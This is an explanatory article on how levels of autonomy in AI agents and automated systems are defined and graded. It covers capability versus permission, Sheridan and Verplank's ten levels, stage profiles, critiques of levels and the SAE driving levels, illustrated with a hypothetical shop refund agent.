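# Levels of Autonomy in AI Systems: Technical, Socio-technical and Governance Views

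## What autonomy means and what a level rates

A level of autonomy rates how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts without people. Most published scales range from a system that does nothing until a person invokes it to one that works with no human involvement, with a handful of steps in between. Engineers wrote early scales for remotely operated undersea vehicles and later ones for cars. In the past few years, researchers, companies and public bodies have written new ones for AI agents, meaning software that uses one or more AI models and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to reach a goal. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the research lab of France's data protection authority, counts around ten competing definitions of an AI agent in a February 2026 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

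People want to grade autonomy for practical reasons. Developers must decide when an agent should stop and ask, buyers want to compare products, and regulators want oversight to match independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, warn that without gradations, a single standard would cover both software that runs a fixed workflow and software that acts on its own. They argue that such a standard would either burden the workflow needlessly or leave the independent system under-supervised. Liability is another reason. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, chose their levels partly because they bear on who is responsible when a person and a machine do a job together.

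Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do.

A hypothetical shop runs a refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, 800 of them for less than £50. The agent can read the customer's message, look up the order, check the returns policy, work out the sum and send the money without help. Its developers nevertheless built it to stop and ask a member of staff before every payment. The shop's managers have decided that it may pay only refunds under £50 on its own. Three people could give this agent three different grades and all be right, because "autonomy" can refer to what the agent is able to do, what it was built to do or what it is allowed to do, which usually match but differ here.

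### Automation, autonomy and agency

Automation is a machine's performance of a function that a person could perform. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. The two overlap, and many writers place them on a single scale with autonomy at the far end. Simmler and Frischknecht use "automation" for how tasks are divided between human and machine, and "autonomy" for how much freedom the machine has in doing its share. In their example, a diagnostic program that settles on a diagnosis and orders the medication is more automated than one that only suggests diagnoses to a physician. The program is more autonomous if it draws data from other systems and learns from earlier cases than if it applies fixed rules to a closed dataset. They also describe a self-driving car that responds to its inputs only in predefined ways. It is fully automated because no human drives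 it, but they would rate it less autonomous than a car that learns.

The same car is highly autonomous by the plainer definition, which concerns human involvement. Neither definition is wrong, but readers need to know which one a grade is based on. The involvement definition is common in recent work on AI agents. For example, the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates an agent's autonomy as low if the agent often pauses for approval and high if it decides and acts alone.

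Standards bodies disagree on what autonomy means. Under the much stricter definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, an autonomous system can modify its own goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. The refund agent fails that test however many payments it makes alone, because it never changes its goal or domain of use. In ISO/IEC's terms it is automated and, because people constrain it, "heteronomous". The standard therefore describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of *automation*, whereas the definitions of an AI system in the OECD's *What is AI?* and the EU AI Act refer to varying levels of *autonomy*. The British standards body BSI (2024), in a draft vocabulary for new kinds of aviation, defines autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control,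 which is close to the involvement sense. The engineers who maintain the best-known scale, the driving levels of the standards body SAE, avoid the word. One of them told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that "autonomous" suggests a car with something like self-governance.

Agency is distinct from autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. "Intention" here means only an impetus for action, so the definition doesn't depend on whether software has a mind. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Two of its examples show why both terms are needed. An agent that runs in the background all day, doing large volumes of sums with a calculator as its only tool, has low agency because it can do little, and high autonomy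 because nobody is involved. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before going on has higher agency and lower autonomy.

Someone who has to control an agent can limit its agency or its autonomy. Taking away the refund agent's access to the payment system would lower its agency, while making it ask before using that access would lower its autonomy. An agent that asks first can still send a wrong payment if the employee approves the request without reading it, which is impossible for an agent with no payment tool.

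Other writers draw the boundary between autonomy and agency differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four components of agency, along with efficacy (how far the system can perceive and change its environment), goal complexity and generality. Their efficacy component covers much of what Feng and colleagues call agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, which is defensible because its experiments vary no other component of agency. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but a reader who carries a finding about "agency" from one work to another may mistake a finding about supervision for one about tools.

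### Capability and permission

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Permitted autonomy is the most independence that an organisation or a law allows a system in a given use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting, including the rules in force, the people it serves and the oversight around it. A robot that can give patients their medication still needs authority to do so in a clinic, and one that is allowed to run unattended in a warehouse may not be allowed to do so in a care home.

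*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee. An employee may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first, or may have authority only within a narrow scope. These limits aren't seen as a judgment of the employee's competence. Employers have long separated capability from permission, for example through expense limits, and the framework turns this separation into a procedure for approving agents.

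*ARC* goes a little too far in calling capability invariant across settings. The warehouse robot navigates well among shelves but may be worse at moving among frail residents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar point about software agents, whose profiles can vary hugely with the environment and tools around the same underlying model. Capability therefore also has to be described for a particular setting. A decision by managers still doesn't change it, so when the shop lowers its limit from £50 to £20, the refund agent loses permission but is as capable as before.

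### Three views of one system

These distinctions divide most writing on levels of autonomy into three views. The technical view concerns what the system can do alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy in this way, as "the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control", and rate it on a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy).

The socio-technical view concerns how the system and the people around it share work and control. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, treats autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. A deployment is a particular system in use, with its tools, permissions, users and setting. On this account, the autonomy of a model on its own is undefined.

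Anthropic's data give that claim some support. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch the approvals off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched them off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the only cause, each release should have produced a jump. The data come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Still, the data strongly suggest that a system's autonomy is not fixed when it is built.

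Feng and colleagues, who name five levels after the role left to the user, also belong here, though their emphasis differs. They treat autonomy as the developer's design decision, while Anthropic's account adds what users then do with the design. If the shop's staff got into the habit of approving every refund unread, the refund agent's deployment would become considerably more autonomous even though its design was unchanged.

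The governance view concerns what the system may do and who answers for it. Zheng and colleagues define an "allowed autonomy level" as the autonomy that an organisation authorises an agent to exercise in light of risk, oversight and accountability. They add that this level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar approach based on rights. Its six levels differ in what a system has the right to do with no human present at the moment of action: access data at every level, use tools from level three, take consequential actions from level four, and delegate to other agents from level five.

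The refund agent's grades now look like this.

| View | Grade of the refund agent | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | High: it can carry all 1,000 daily requests through alone | A different model or different tools |
| Socio-technical | Low: it stops for a member of staff before every payment | A redesign, or a change in how staff use it |
| Governance | In between: it may pay the refunds under £50 unasked | A decision by the managers, or a new law |

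Comparing the grades reveals a mismatch that a single grade would hide. This shop's staff approve up to 800 small refunds a day that the shop's own policy would let the agent pay. That may be prudent for a new system, or it may be an oversight.

The division into three is a way of ordering the literature, not a standard, and published definitions can span more than one category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, yet their level A.2 requires the person in charge to stay engaged and ready to take control, which describes a working arrangement. The OECD combines ability and authorisation by defining autonomy as how far a system can learn or act without human involvement once people have delegated autonomy to it. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed eleven regulatory texts and industry frameworks and found that they persistently confuse a model's capability with the architecture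 of the agent around it, and treat autonomy as a single quantity.

### What a rank can carry

A level is a rank on an ordered scale. It shows which of two systems has more autonomy, but not how much more. Level 4 does not mean twice as much autonomy as level 2, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. Because only the order of the numbers matters, a scale numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could be renumbered 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 without changing the information it carries.

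This rules out some ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging. Suppose one department has two agents, at levels 2 and 4, and another has two agents at level 3. Both average 3. Under the second numbering, the first department averages (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and the second still averages 3, although nothing about the agents has changed. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales of measurement, as saying that computing means is "of questionable propriety" when only rank order is known. Counts remain valid, because a statement such as "One of our two agents is at level 4 or above" stays true however anyone numbers the scale.

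Some researchers want more than ranks. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) pairs an ordered level with a separate "degree of autonomy" on a ratio scale, where statements like "twice as much" would make sense. It also describes an earlier measure that averages the levels of automation in five parts of problem-solving:

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta_D + \delta_E + \delta_S + \delta_I + \delta_V}{n}$$

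The terms are the levels for defining a problem, exploring options, selecting one, implementing it and verifying the result, and *n* is the number of these capabilities considered. If each term is only a rank, the formula has the same problem as the two departments, and the decimal places in its output are meaningless.

Anthropic is more careful about this than most. It had a model score individual agent actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. Automated checks of system health averaged 8.0, and moving reactive chemicals around laboratories averaged 2.9. The company treats the scores as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements, so a reader may conclude that the health checks run more independently, but not that they run nearly three times as independently. Anthropic is not entirely consistent, though, because averaging the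 scores assumes that the steps between them are roughly equal.

A deeper objection to levels is that autonomy may have no single order. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* treats autonomy as continuous, with several dimensions that include how far a system directs itself and how far it can manage without help. An agent that constantly checks small details but makes large decisions alone is not obviously more or less autonomous than one that does the opposite. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports a 2013 argument that discrete levels are "meaningless at best, dangerous to entertain at worst". That seems too strong, since the 2024 paper also records how much engineers rely on levels to compare systems. Assigning levels to kinds of task rather than to whole systems helps a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has organisations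 choose autonomy separately for each class of task, so the refund agent could reasonably have one level for answering questions about a return and a lower one for sending money.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. For example, an agent might work alone and stop only for a person to approve consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues put approval of actions at level 3 of five; at their level 4, people set goals and limits beforehand and approve no individual steps. Feng and colleagues also use five levels but put the approving user at level 4. Shared terms can differ in meaning too. "Collaborator" refers to the AI at level 3 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reprint, but to the user at level 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Systems with quite different arrangements for human approval could therefore satisfy a contract that calls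 for "a level 3 agent" without naming the scale.

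## Dividing a task between people and machine

Grading a system's autonomy requires knowing what its task consists of and who does each part. Engineers break the task into functions and assign each one to a person, a machine or both, a process they call function allocation.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published a list of what people and machines each do better. The machines' strengths included applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and reasoning deductively. A designer could use the list to assign each function to whichever performs it better. But this makes every function either wholly human or wholly automatic, which excludes a machine that proposes an action and waits for approval, or one that acts unless somebody objects.

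### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan explains in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The 1978 report dealt with remotely operated undersea vehicles, whose mechanical arms a person could steer by hand or leave to a stored routine. The operator of one experimental arm in their laboratory at MIT could hand over the task of taking a nut off a bolt and keep the rest of the job. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled, and if the resistance showed that the nut was still attached, it turned again.

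| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job once the person hands it over | Everything up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with or without the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving |
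| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time before acting | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if its own rules call for it | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Reading any report that comes |

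The most important changes occur between levels 5 and 7. At level 5, the agent acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. If the refund team is away for an hour, a level 5 agent issues no refunds in that time, while a level 6 agent issues all of them. At level 7, the agent tells the person only after it has acted, so the person can no longer veto the action. At levels 8 to 10, the person is told less and less.

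Many writers reprint a version of the 1978 scale that was reworded in 2000, and the differences could matter in a contract. At level 1 of the newer version, the computer gives no help, whereas in 1978 it still carried out the job. Level 6 now gives the person a "restricted" time to object, while the original allowed plenty of time.

As built, the refund agent is at level 5, since it proposes each payment and a member of staff approves it. The scale grades who makes a decision and who puts it into effect, but barely covers who gathered the facts behind it. The agent's level is therefore the same whether the employee approves a refund after reading the customer's message or after seeing only the agent's summary.

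*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) breaks tasks down further, dividing control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each function is assigned to the person, the computer or both, and the combinations are arranged on a single ten-level scale. The intermediate levels were meant to keep the operator involved, and so better able to follow what the system was doing.

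### Four stages and a profile

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages based on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. It gives each stage its own level of automation instead of placing the whole task on a single scale.

Hospital equipment shows how the stages of a task can be automated separately. One device alerts staff to abnormal symptoms, a second combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third recommends a treatment, and a fourth, an infusion pump, delivers the drug. A hospital can automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a physician, or it can have a physician's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment. Because the levels of automation at the four stages are largely independent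 of each other, a system's grade consists of four ranks, one for each stage.

For the refund agent, three ranks per stage are enough: none (a person does the work), partial (the person and the agent share it, or a person must approve it) and full (the agent does it).

| Stage | Work in a refund | Arrangement as built | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reading the message, looking up the order | Agent alone | Full |
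| Analysing it | Checking the policy, working out the sum | Agent alone | Full |
| Selecting an action | Deciding whether to pay | Agent proposes, staff approve | Partial |
| Carrying it out | Sending the money | Agent, once staff approve | Full |

This profile describes what the agent is designed to do. A profile of what it is able to do would have "full" in every row. The two profiles differ in only one cell, the one that the managers' rule on refunds under £50 applies to.

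The table also shows a weakness in the shop's arrangement that the label "level 5" hides. Staff make a decision based on inputs they had no part in producing. If the agent looks up the wrong order but does every later step correctly, its proposal will still look right. The shop could make staff approval a stronger check by changing the first row and leaving the third as it is, for example by showing staff the customer's message next to the order.

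### Ranking two profiles

With four ranks in place of one, comparing two systems takes a rule. Let $a_i$ be system A's level at stage $i$ and $b_i$ system B's. B has more automation than A if

$$b_i \geq a_i \text{ at every stage, and } b_i > a_i \text{ at one or more stages.}$$

System B has more automation than system A if its level is higher at one or more stages and lower at none. Suppose an earlier version of the shop's agent worked the same way, except that staff typed in the payment themselves. The current version has a higher level at the last stage and the same level at the other three, so it has more automation.

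Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, rank systems by their degree of automation. By convention, if two systems automate different stages to the same level, the one that automates the later stage has the higher degree. The convention reflects ordinary practice, because designers who automate a late stage have usually automated the earlier ones too. But taken literally, it can give odd results. For example, an infusion pump that delivers whatever dose a doctor sets would outrank a program that diagnoses patients unaided, if each fully automates its own stage.

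The rule cannot be used to compare two systems when one has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other reaches a later stage at a lower level. For example, one tool might analyse refund requests completely and leave the choice to staff ("full" at stage 2), while another leaves the analysis to staff but suggests what to do ("partial" at stage 3).

Settling the matter would require a scale with meaningful distances between levels and between stages, and nobody has one. Multiplying the stage number by the level number wouldn't work, because the levels are only ranks and renumbering them could reverse the result.

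Many pairs of systems can't be ranked, at least in theory. Three levels at each of four stages allow 81 profiles, which make 3,240 pairs. If one profile ranks above another only when it is higher at some stage and lower at none, 1,215 of those pairs can be ranked, or three in eight. The convention about later stages settles some of the others, and real designs tend to cluster, so a buyer would meet a smaller share of unrankable pairs. But anyone who puts every system on a single scale has ranked those pairs too, usually without noticing.

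### The case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, urged the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force had seen the military services spend heavily on competing definitions and on development roadmaps that treated each level as the next milestone.

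The board objected mainly that levels of autonomy direct attention to the machine. Planners who base a roadmap on them ask which functions the computer should take over next, when it would be more useful to ask what people and the computer can achieve together. According to the board, programmes run this way neglected the displays and tools that let an operator confirm that a vehicle is still following the mission's priorities, so commanders had to fill the gaps with extra staff.

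The board also objected that levels imply that intelligence comes in discrete grades and that engineers can build a whole class of vehicles to a given grade. It saw autonomy as a continuum, from human control of every decision to loose supervision of many decisions delegated to the machine.

The third argument is the strongest against giving a whole system a single grade. A mission involves many functions, some running at the same time, and each can be divided differently between person and computer. The small drones that soldiers operated in 2012 could follow a handful of satellite-navigation waypoints, but a second soldier had to watch the raw video. Navigation was largely automatic and observation almost entirely manual, so no single level could have described both.

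The board doesn't blame Sheridan for this. It describes his levels as a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given moment, which popular accounts turned into a ladder of increasing difficulty. The report claims that levels lead to brittle designs, meaning ones that fail when conditions change, but it doesn't compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. The claim rests on the members' judgement of the programmes they reviewed. Their judgement deserves some weight, but poor design and rushed deployment, which the board also describes at length, could have caused the same failures.

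### Echelons, timelines and trade-offs

The Defense Science Board proposed looking at a design in three ways instead of assigning it a level of autonomy. It called this a "candidate" framework and expected others to refine it.

The cognitive echelon view focuses on whose work the automation supports. An echelon is a rank in the chain of command, and the report uses three: the operator of a vehicle or sensor, the leader of a section or team, and the mission commander. Most automation then in service helped the operator by steering between waypoints or pointing cameras. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software was well suited to the job.

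The timeline view divides the mission into three phases: initiation, implementation and termination. Software can plan the route and handle takeoff, watch for changes that make the plan obsolete, then bring the aircraft home and sort the data. The division of work may differ between phases and change within a phase when something unexpected happens.

The third view covers five trade-offs that automation can upset:

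- **Fitness:** the best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones.
- **Plans:** carrying out a plan efficiently against checking thoroughly whether it still applies.
- **Impact:** central control against distributed control.
- **Perspectives:** the local view against the overall picture.
- **Responsibility:** short-term goals against long-term ones.

The board's examples come mostly from drones. The Predator gathered so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. This was a failure of perspectives, and no one could have predicted it from the level assigned to the aircraft. In another example, the board recommends more automation, estimating that automating take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating cost by 30%.

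The echelon, timeline and fitness views each cover something about the shop's refund agent that the four-stage profile leaves out. The echelons might be the employee who handles a request, the team leader who watches the queue and the manager who sets the returns policy. The agent automates only the employee's work. If a faulty product brings in 300 similar requests in one morning, the agent will process them one at a time, and nothing in its design alerts the team leader to the pattern. The timeline view includes what happens after the refund decision, such as who takes over when a customer disputes it a week later. The fitness view includes how the agent copes with unusual conditions, since an agent tuned to the current policy may do well on ordinary returns but badly during a product recall.

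The framework doesn't grade systems, though, so a buyer can't use it to rank two products and a regulator can't tie duties to a grade. It works as a list of questions for designers, which is what the board wanted, but people who need to compare or regulate systems will still look for some kind of scale.

The Defense Science Board's later *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) partly returned to stages. It sorts the underlying technologies into "sense", "think/decide", "act" and "team". The first three closely resemble the stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, and the fourth covers what the board had said levels leave out.

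### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extended the board's argument. The two aren't fully independent, since the board's report repeatedly cites earlier work by David Woods, one of the paper's four authors.

The first "myth" Bradshaw and colleagues describe is that autonomy has one dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can take care of itself, from self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capability and permission, but they add the question of what happens when the two don't match. A machine with little of either is a burden to its operators. If it has high self-directedness but low self-sufficiency, people are trusting it too much. If it has the opposite combination, they are relying on it too little.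 Their example is the early Mars rovers, which NASA managed in detail through a large team of engineers because a failure would have cost so much. Even a machine with plenty of both can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or what it will do next.

The refund agent can do everything but is allowed to do little, so it falls into the under-reliance corner with the rovers. That label is a bit hasty, because it presupposes that the machine is competent enough in the current situation, and a shop with a new agent may not know that yet.

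The second myth the paper describes is that levels of autonomy give development roadmaps a scientific basis. Against this, the paper adds seven objections to the board's, some of which repeat points the board had made. One of the new objections is that levels treat reasoning, deciding and acting as more or less of the same thing, when they are different kinds of work. The paper also argues that the order of the levels is unreliable, because it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher".

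Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that automating part of a job changes the rest of it. They call the belief that the rest stays the same the "substitution myth". Before the refund agent, an employee read a message, formed a view of the customer's case and paid the refund. Now the employee judges the agent's proposals, which takes a different skill and different information, such as why the agent proposed £38 and not £45. A function allocation table that only moves existing tasks between person and machine leaves out this new work.

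### What a profile repairs

Parasuraman and colleagues' profile predates both critiques, but it answers some of the objections well. It doesn't grade the machine's intelligence, because a "full" beside a stage records only who does the work. It also separates gathering facts from deciding and acting, which addresses much of the complaint about interchangeable work. Where the order is unreliable, the ranking rule gives no ranking.

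The objection about several levels at once needs a more careful answer, because a profile shows different levels only across the stages of one function. A drone that navigates and observes at the same time needs a profile for each function, and if the division changes between take-off and landing, it needs a set for each phase. Two functions and three phases make six profiles of four ranks each. Jamieson and Skraaning warn in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this approach leads to a separate description of every situation, with no general prediction left for a designer to use. They are right about prediction, but six short profiles are still manageable for someone who only has to record how a particular system works.

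Profiles do less well at describing work in which several things happen at once. The four stages suggest a sequence, and Bradshaw and colleagues criticize levels for making simultaneous activity look sequential. AI agents make this problem worse because one step can belong to two stages. An agent that emails a customer to ask for a photograph of the damage has carried out an action, but its purpose is to acquire information. Two careful people filling in the table could put that step in different rows.

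The profile also leaves out context. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat manages a living room well on its own but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Its profile would be the same in both places. A grade therefore needs a description of the conditions it assumes. The driving levels include that description in the scale itself.

A profile barely addresses the board's main objection, about attention to the machine. It lists what the person does, but only as whatever the machine doesn't do. It doesn't record whether the person can see what the agent is doing, interrupt it or correct it. The old ten-level scale was slightly better here, because its upper levels distinguish an agent that always reports from one that reports only on request.

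Shneiderman (2020) takes this furthest by putting automation and human control on separate axes. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, more automation always means less human control, but Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A version of the refund agent might pay small refunds at once while staff watch a live list, with a button to pause all payments and a setting for the limit. That version is more automated at the selection stage than the present one, yet it could give staff more real control than they have now, when they click through up to 1,000 separate approvals a day. Neither the ladder nor the profile can represent an increase in both automation and human control.

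### The dispute of 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a position paper by Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 scheme, together with a set of replies. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels give inconsistent results and that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still wanted to keep levels because he thought they were handy and that human-factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. He proposed finer-grained models tested in more realistic settings, and cited the adoption of the driving levels as evidence that people find such scales useful.

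The title of Endsley's reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*, is also its thesis. The claim fits the reasoning of the 1999 paper. If designers can keep a person involved by choosing an intermediate level of automation, then the level is a real design decision, whatever else they have to decide.

Critics had complained that the scale gave no guidance on system design. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that such guidance "was never intended" and that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Sheridan's position is an effective answer to the board, which was attacking the roadmaps that others had built on the scale. It doesn't help Kaber much, since he wanted levels that designers could use to predict results.

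Jamieson and Skraaning concentrate on prediction. The best evidence for it pools 18 experiments, only four of which included participants who weren't students. When they compared the results from skilled or military operators with those from their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant staff, they found no consistent pattern. They also doubt that more data will make the approach work, and quote a 1985 warning that methods for allocating functions needed data on human performance that did not exist and "probably never will".

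Their evidence from practice is more striking. A working group convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written policies with rigid levels of flight-deck automation, but dropped the policies after trying them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations didn't fit a single order from less to more automation. The new policies let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent several meetings on the ten levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

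The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than the workshop because the airlines had tried the idea in daily operation. But it covers only one use, telling pilots how to work. A set of levels too rigid for that purpose could still be adequate for describing a product to its buyers.

Jamieson and Skraaning are least persuaded by Kaber's argument that there is nothing better to replace levels with. They reply that the lack of a rival doesn't make a theory that predicts badly any more accurate, and that keeping the theory discourages the search for a better one. This seems right about prediction, but it has less force against Sheridan's use of levels, because people who share work with a machine need words for the arrangement whether or not those words help predict anything. For example, it is useful to tell a new employee that "the agent acts unless you stop it."

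The critics also faced questions in their own design work that no ladder or profile covers. While planning how people would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that coordinates the others. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or whether this should happen where the whole crew can follow it.

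## Stating operating conditions and fallback: the driving levels

The best-known scale of automation runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where a car can drive itself wherever a person could. It comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually known as J3016. SAE took most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, added level 5 and issued the first edition in 2014. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the driving levels take account of where a system is meant to work and who must act when it can't continue.

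In September 2026, SAE International (2026) published a new edition under the same title. It keeps the six levels but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary".

### The driving task

The levels divide up a fixed list of work, which SAE calls the dynamic driving task. In the 2021 edition the list has six parts:

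- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn or gestures

The driving task doesn't include choosing the destination or the time of travel. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger to the airport therefore performs the whole driving task, even though the passenger chose where to go.

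A system counts as driving automation only if it does part of this work on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is level 1.

SAE assigns levels to individual features rather than to whole cars, so the level at which a car is operating depends on which feature is on. One car might offer adaptive cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4.

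### Operating conditions and fallback

A driving feature's operating conditions, which SAE calls its operational design domain, are the circumstances its makers designed it for. They can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day, the speed and the presence of things like lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

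All the operating conditions have to hold at once, but a brief lapse doesn't have to end automated driving. A feature that needs visible lane markings may get past a short faded stretch by following a digital map or the car in front. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions. A person who performs the fallback can carry on driving, but a system has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. For example, a driverless vehicle that develops a fault in a city centre may switch on its hazard lights, park at the side of the road and call for help. In other cases, it may just stop in its lane.

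| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

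SAE treats levels 1 to 4 as incomplete descriptions unless the operating conditions are also stated, as in "level 3, in heavy traffic on certain motorways".

### Who monitors and who takes over

Levels 2, 3 and 4 can feel much the same from the driver's seat, because the car steers and controls its speed in all three. They differ in who watches the road and who takes over when the system can't continue.

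At level 2, the car may hold its lane for an hour without help, but the driver still has to watch the road and notice a cyclist the car fails to detect. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, states that anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

At level 3, the system monitors the road, and the person only has to be "receptive". SAE illustrates the difference between monitoring and being receptive with a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. When a level 3 system nears the edge of its operating conditions or detects a fault, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to obvious breakdowns that trigger no request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but SAE doesn't expect them to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

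At level 4, the system handles the fallback too, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. A level 4 motorway feature may still alert that passenger shortly before the motorway ends. If the passenger is asleep, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself. A car that can do this only some of the time, such as when there is an empty hard shoulder, and otherwise needs a person is still at level 3.

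Level 5 differs from level 4 only in its operating conditions. A level 5 system can drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could manage. It may stop and wait during a flood or white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would. SAE would still classify a car as level 5 if it worked only in the United States, provided the reason was legal or commercial, not technical.

### A statement of design intent

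A driving level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do and what role that leaves to people. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 while a test driver supervises it on public roads. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car is still responsible for the fallback. A level 5 car that encounters one road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to level 4.

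The driving levels don't rank systems by technical ability. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more technical ability.

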